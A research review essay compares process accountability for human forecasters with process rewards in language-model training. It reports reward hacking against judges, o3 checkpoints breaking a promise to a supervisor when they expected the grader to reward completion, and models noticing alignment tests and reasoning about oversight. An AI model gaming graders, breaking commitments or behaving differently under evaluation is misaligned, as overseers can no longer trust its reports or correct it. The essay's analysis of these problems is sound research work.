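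Process scores may also help by keeping a model exploring, which should matter more when the obvious approach fails. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained models to analyse data. With the outcome reward alone, the randomness of the model's choices, measured by entropy, fell to about 0.12 after 200 steps and the reward stopped rising. With process rewards, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising. The human evidence on exploration is mixed. People running the virtual lemonade stand explored more when they had to justify their strategy, but the tournament's organizers suspected that process accountability had weakened forecasters' reasons to look for better methods.

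### Skill

Better-qualified maternity-care providers may have responded more strongly to pay for results, while larger models gained more from PAPO's process signal. But the better-qualified providers did about equally well when paid for following recommended practice, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

The pattern in models probably comes from the gate. PAPO compares reasoning only among correct answers, so a group must contain at least two correct answers. With eight attempts per group, the chance of that is 19 percent for a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time and 74 percent for one that succeeds 30 percent of the time. A more capable model therefore receives the process signal more often.

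If this is right, the gain should depend more on accuracy than on size, as Tan and colleagues' results suggest. SmolLM3 has only 3 billion parameters but was the most accurate of their five models after outcome-only training. Its average on the mathematics tests rose by 4.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the Qwen model of the same size. The gains from Yan and colleagues' blend, which also rewards milestones in wrong answers, do not follow this pattern. With DAPO, the blend added 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1 points on their combined test set for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

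The larger gains for capable models are a reason to use an outcome-first gate with them, but not evidence that organizations should focus process evaluation on their most skilled employees.

### Explanations that readers can check

In the tournament, people who were held accountable for their process wrote comments that persuaded readers more often. A model's written reasoning can also be valuable to readers, but an outcome reward does not directly train the model to keep it readable. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that reasoning can improve a model's accuracy even when people can't understand it.

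Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a model's solution to a grade-school math problem was correct. As the model trained for correctness alone, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not solve reliably, where readers most needed to find mistakes.

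Yu and colleagues found that outcome-only training had mixed effects across their 40 tasks. The reasoning became a poorer guide to the answer on 17 tasks and had less influence on the answer on 19. They tested influence by cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the model's answer became less likely. Where both measures ended up low, models trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well.

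Released models can also be more accurate without their reasoning being more useful to readers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models the start of a stronger model's reasoning and tested whether they could finish the problem. Across 12 models, higher accuracy went with slightly less useful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so a model can do well on both. Scores from existing reward models did not track usefulness, so a developer who wants helpful explanations may have to reward them separately.

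Training a model to write solutions that people can check can reduce its accuracy. After Kirchner and colleagues trained their model against a small verifier, it solved more problems than it had before reinforcement learning, and people could check its solutions just as well. But it reached only about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for the model trained for correctness alone, according to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

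Kim and Lee avoided this drawback by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver answered 57.0 percent of test problems correctly, and the rewritten solutions were correct 56.9 percent of the time. A single model trained for both goals reached 22.3 percent. They did not test the rewritten solutions on people. A rewritten solution can also be easy to check without revealing how the solver reached its answer.

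This division of labour may explain why the loss of accuracy was smaller for people. A forecaster can think however she likes and then write a comment for her readers. If a model has to solve the problem in the same text that it writes for a reader, making that text readable can interfere with solving it. The loss also depends on how strict the standard for readability is. Yu and colleagues' reward for clear reasoning left accuracy unchanged, perhaps because it required only that a reader could recover the answer, not that every step was present.

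Persuasive reasoning can also be wrong. Comments that changed readers' forecasts in the tournament usually made them more accurate, but training can make wrong solutions more convincing, as it did for the sneaky role in Kirchner and colleagues' study. In a pilot study, which the researchers say had design flaws, people became worse at spotting the errors as training went on. A process reward for models should therefore depend on whether explanations help readers judge correctly, as in the later forecasting tournaments that rewarded comments for improving readers' accuracy.

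Some developers want a model's reasoning to disclose what influenced its answer, even if the answer is easy to check. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a method for cases where the reward is flawed. A separate model compares high- and low-scoring responses, infers what earns a high reward and writes a description of it. The developer then trains the original model to state that description in its reasoning, so that a reader can see what the model is optimising for.

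*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewards disclosure directly. The researchers add something to the prompt that may sway the answer, and a judge model decides whether the answer changed in the expected way and whether the model explains why in its reasoning. The model earns the most when both are true and nothing when neither is, so it can earn more by following a misleading hint and admitting it than by ignoring the hint. A developer who uses this reward would also need to reward the model for resisting bad influences.

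## Where the comparison with people fails

Evaluation can change people and models in similar ways for different reasons, so the similarity may not hold under new conditions. A forecaster who knows that others will rate her reasoning can change how she works before they do. She may resent a bad score that came from bad luck, ignore advice that doesn't fit the case, or quit. Training has no real counterpart to some of these mechanisms but probably does to others, though some recent writers argue that it has none.

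### Acting in expectation of a judgment

According to Cranefield and Oren's survey *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), social psychologists treat accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's thoughts, beliefs or actions. Before the first scored question, the tournament's organizers told forecasters how they would be judged, so the scheme could affect even their first forecast. A reward, by contrast, changes a model only after it has responded. If a developer changes the reward rule, the model's next response still comes from the same probabilities as before.

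DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that accountability is different in kind from optimization. He imagines an AI agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. Loosening a numerical tolerance might let the simulation finish while hiding a real instability. A scientist considering that shortcut would know it could damage her career, and that would affect her choice. Engineers can alter or shut down the agent afterwards, but DeBardeleben calls this engineering feedback. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, also treats updates to an AI system as a separate stage that follows the sanction. He quotes Bovens's remark that many actors anticipate a negative verdict and adjust their policies in advance.

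But repeated updates might teach a model to anticipate what the grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from before any safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

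| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The copies differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leadership, so the late checkpoint was acting on an expectation about reward. The difference between copies is more informative than either rate alone, because both sets of documents made honesty more prominent and lowered the early checkpoint's rate.

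Other evidence relies on what models write. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI report that o3 increasingly reasoned about grading and oversight during the same training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which o3 remarked that the task looked like an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. A LessWrong post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, questions how the researchers read their transcripts. Højmark and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss on those grounds because they measured what the models did.

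DeBardeleben accepts that future systems could become sensitive to consequences, but says that most deployed ones have no lasting interests to protect. They may not need such interests, however. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI agents, answers a similar objection by defining "want" purely in terms of behaviour. On that definition, an agent wants a goal if it acts in ways that tend to bring it about, even if it feels no fear or satisfaction.

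At least some models therefore seem to anticipate evaluation, but this does not necessarily bring the benefits found in people. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that only quite specialized forms of accountability make people think more self-critically. The laboratory experiments used one of these forms, in which people did not know what the evaluator wanted. A model trained against one judge for hundreds of updates is more like a person who already knows what the evaluator wants.

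Højmark and colleagues' method could test for the useful kind of anticipation. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents that describe a grader examining reasoning, and another on documents that describe a grader checking only answers. If the copy that expects its reasoning to be examined checks its work more carefully than the other before receiving any new reward, process accountability would have a counterpart in models.

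### Insurance and variance reduction

The tournament's organizers defended process accountability as legitimate by arguing that it protects against bad luck. For people, this protection is a form of insurance. Someone who prefers a guaranteed $45 to an even chance of $0 or $100 gives up $5 on average to avoid the risk. She values the guarantee even if she learns nothing from it.

A model needs no such insurance, because a reward of 0 is just a number in an update formula. But noise still slows its learning. If one method solves a problem 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent, the algorithm would need about 200 attempts with each before the difference was twice its standard error. If the checker reversed one verdict in ten at random, the measured gap would shrink from 10 points to 8, and the number of attempts would rise to about 310. A score with the same 10-point gap but a quarter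 of the original variance would need only about 50.

In AI training, reducing the variance of a score is useful only for the information it provides about which method is better. If everyone already knew that, a steadier score would not improve training, but a worker who dislikes risk would still want steadier pay. A developer can also reduce variance by generating more responses, whereas an analyst who makes three important forecasts a year cannot make 200.

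Reducing noise can introduce a worse problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias, such as a preference for long answers, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Averaging over more responses reduces the noise but not the bias. A process score with little noise and a large bias would therefore efficiently train a model to produce whatever the judge is biased toward.

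Rare signals also slow learning. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, about 56 percent of responses under PAPO still had a nonzero advantage late in training, and so could contribute to learning, compared with 31 percent under the outcome reward alone. PAPO with four responses per problem also beat outcome-only training with eight on the competition test, so the process score partly substituted for extra attempts.

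The arithmetic for weighting a noisy measure is much the same for employees and AI models. A noisy measure deserves less weight in a risk-averse employee's contract, and a developer with a limited computing budget also has reason to avoid noise. This similarity is a good argument for weighting scores by their reliability. But it doesn't show that process evaluation is fairer to a model, and fairness is a large part of its appeal to people.

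To measure how much a process score helps beyond reducing variance, a developer could randomly reverse a known share of outcome rewards. One group of models would train with a process score added, and another would use the same amount of computation to generate more responses. If both groups recovered equally well from the reversed rewards, the process score would have been just one way to reduce variance.

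### Advice that a person can decline

The organizers urged forecasters to decide for themselves which guidelines to stress in each case. Chang and colleagues call this "autonomous-professional" process accountability and place it between assembly-line rules and a vague request for justification. A forecaster who thought past cases were a poor guide to a new kind of conflict could say so in her comment and still earn a good rating.

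A scored step leaves less room for this, because whenever responses differ in that step, the score affects which of them training makes more likely. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that behaviour that maximizes the total process reward is guaranteed to maximize the outcome reward too only if, at every point in the task, each action that is best for process is also among the best for outcome. The guarantee can fail even when two actions tie for best on process, since the process reward then gives the model no reason to avoid the one that is worse for outcome.

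Suppose a model can solve a counting problem with a formula or by listing every case. The judge favors formulas, but on this problem the model makes more mistakes when it uses one.

| | Formula | Listing |
|---|---|---|
| Process score | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Chance of a correct answer | 60% | 80% |
| Average reward, process weight 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Average reward, process weight 25% | 0.68 | 0.70 |

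With equal weights on process and outcome, training favours using a formula, even though listing the cases fails less often. Listing earns a higher reward only if process gets less than about 29 percent of the weight. A person told to "prefer formulas" could notice the exception and list the cases.

Behaviour that the reward leaves out can also disappear. The voice assistant in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) had learned to start using tools before the user finished speaking. Its developers then rewarded it for correctness, thoroughness and brevity, but gave little or nothing for an early start. On one type of question, the share of early starts fell from 100 to 21 percent. Raising the bonus for starting early restored much, but not all, of the behaviour, because the bonus competed with the larger reward for correctness.

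Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that systems trained on human feedback cannot follow norms at all. A norm puts some actions off limits, but Sarma says such training combines all values into a single number, so any value can be traded for another. Sarma contrasts an autopilot, which keeps optimizing when its instruments disagree, with a pilot, who stops because it would be wrong to continue.

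This argument wrongly applies a fact about the training algorithm to the model it produces. Training does use a single number, but the finished model writes by sampling from learned probabilities, and nothing requires it to calculate or maximize its old reward. A proof about the training objective can't show whether the model reliably refuses certain actions, because that is a question about the model's behaviour.

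Developers can decide how much discretion to leave a model, which is the best reply to the worry about discretion. They can teach a method without scoring it, use shaping rewards that cancel out, or instruct the judge to accept any valid approach. People also have less freedom than the tournament suggests, since Patil and colleagues found that process accountability makes them stick with a recommended method even when it fails.

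Researchers could measure the difference in discretion between people and models by giving both the same task and a recommended method that works on most problems but not all. If models trained with a process score abandoned the method when it failed about as often as people held accountable for their process did, the difference would be one of degree. Researchers would also have to check how often each group abandoned the method when it worked.

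### Who leaves and which model survives

Evaluation changes who does a job as well as how they do it. In the tournament's teams, 85 percent of forecasters under outcome accountability stayed to the end, compared with 81 percent under process accountability and 80 percent under hybrid accountability. Some professions use evaluation to keep people out. Cranefield and Oren describe how professional associations gained a monopoly over practice in return for policing their members' competence. When schools began dismissing weak teachers, part of any improvement could have come from replacing them.

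Developers also select among models. They might train several and release one, or keep an early checkpoint because a later one does worse on a test. Selection doesn't depend on the model having fear, pride or a sense of fairness, so it may be the part of the analogy that holds best.

Choosing among trained models still differs from choosing among employees in two ways. Models do not resign or apply elsewhere, so a developer never loses a good one because the evaluation seemed unfair. Employees mostly acquired their skills and habits elsewhere, whereas every checkpoint from a training run has learned from the same reward, and a flaw in that reward may affect all the later checkpoints. In Tan and colleagues' process-only run, choosing the checkpoint with the highest process score would have selected one whose accuracy had collapsed. Selecting a checkpoint is therefore comparable to hiring and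 dismissing employees only if the developer judges the candidates by something they were not trained on.

Selecting individual responses is a gentler use of a score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares it with changing a model's parameters. If a developer generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the KL divergence from the model's original behaviour is at most

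$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Selection from $n$ candidates also makes no response more than $n$ times as likely as before. With 96 candidates, a response the model writes once in 10,000 attempts would appear less than 1 percent of the time. Parameter updates have no such built-in limit. But Wahi warns that the size of the change alone does not determine the danger, because a small change can be enough to favour a trick the model already uses fairly often.

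To compare selection with training directly, developers could train several models on outcomes alone and use the process score only to choose among them. If the chosen model did as well on an independent test as a model trained on the process score, developers could get the benefit of the score while optimizing against it less strongly. The evidence on hiring and dismissal would then be more relevant to them than the evidence on incentives.

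### Ten scores and hundreds of updates

A forecaster in the tournament received about ten monthly process scores. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, each update used eight responses to each of 128 problems, a total of 1,024. A judge scoring every response would need only 103 updates to exceed the tournament's total of 105,216 ratings. The tournament also used many different raters, whereas the model had the same judge throughout.

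Small advantages compound over many updates. For example, if one response in 1,000 contains a trick that fools the judge, each update might raise the odds of using it by 5 percent.

| Updates | Share of responses with the trick |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 200 | 95% |

After ten updates, the score would still look sound. Someone who examined 500 responses would have a 44 percent chance of finding no example of the trick. After 200 updates, nearly every response would contain it.

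*Rubric Dropout* (2026) documents a similar delay in models trained on medical questions. For about 240 steps, the judge's score and an independent measure of quality rose together. Quality then peaked at 31.2 percent and had fallen by step 600, while the judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, quality fell by 22 points from its peak.

A researcher who stopped at step 240 would have concluded that the score was a good guide. The tournament's results have the same limitation. A process score did little harm there, but the pressure was mild, and even a badly flawed score can work well under mild pressure. We can't tell from these results what would happen if people or models spent hundreds of rounds searching for the score's weaknesses.

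*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that the gap between score and quality grows as optimization gets stronger. Updating the reward model with new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less than the one before.

A defender of the analogy could reply that counting updates understates the pressure people can exert. A clever employee may need only an afternoon, not hundreds of attempts, to see how to exploit a bonus scheme, and she can then tell her colleagues. Optimizing a model can also lead to an exploit in few steps. Wahi describes a system in which one revision to a prompt raised a judge's approval of the stated rationales from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying vocabulary the judge favoured, but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

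Heavy optimization is also harmless if the score's errors don't affect the ranking. A judge that scores every response 0.2 too high will still rank better responses higher. The risk comes from behaviours that are overscored relative to others, and the tournament's hidden formula and multiple raters made these harder to find.

This reply makes a persuasive case that people can quickly exploit scores when they have a reason to, but it also makes the tournament less reassuring. The mild result may only mean that these forecasters had little reason or opportunity to do so. Schemes that have affected pay for years are a better comparison for training than a ten-month tournament.

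A tournament could test whether process scores still track accuracy when forecasters have strong reasons to raise them. It could publish its process formula, award large prizes for high process scores and run for several seasons. If high scores still went with accurate forecasts at the end, the human evidence would be more informative about scores under pressure. For models, researchers could compare one fixed judge with a changing panel and measure quality independently throughout training. If the panel's scores still tracked quality after thousands of updates, the tournament's variety of raters would be worth copying.

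### Explanations written for an evaluator

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, ask whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. Tetlock and Mellers had the same worry about intelligence analysts. Rewarding or penalizing what a model writes can likewise make its stated reasoning a poorer guide to what it does. The comparison with people may hold here more closely than developers would like. For both analysts and models, the useful evidence is whether an explanation still predicts later behaviour once it affects the score.
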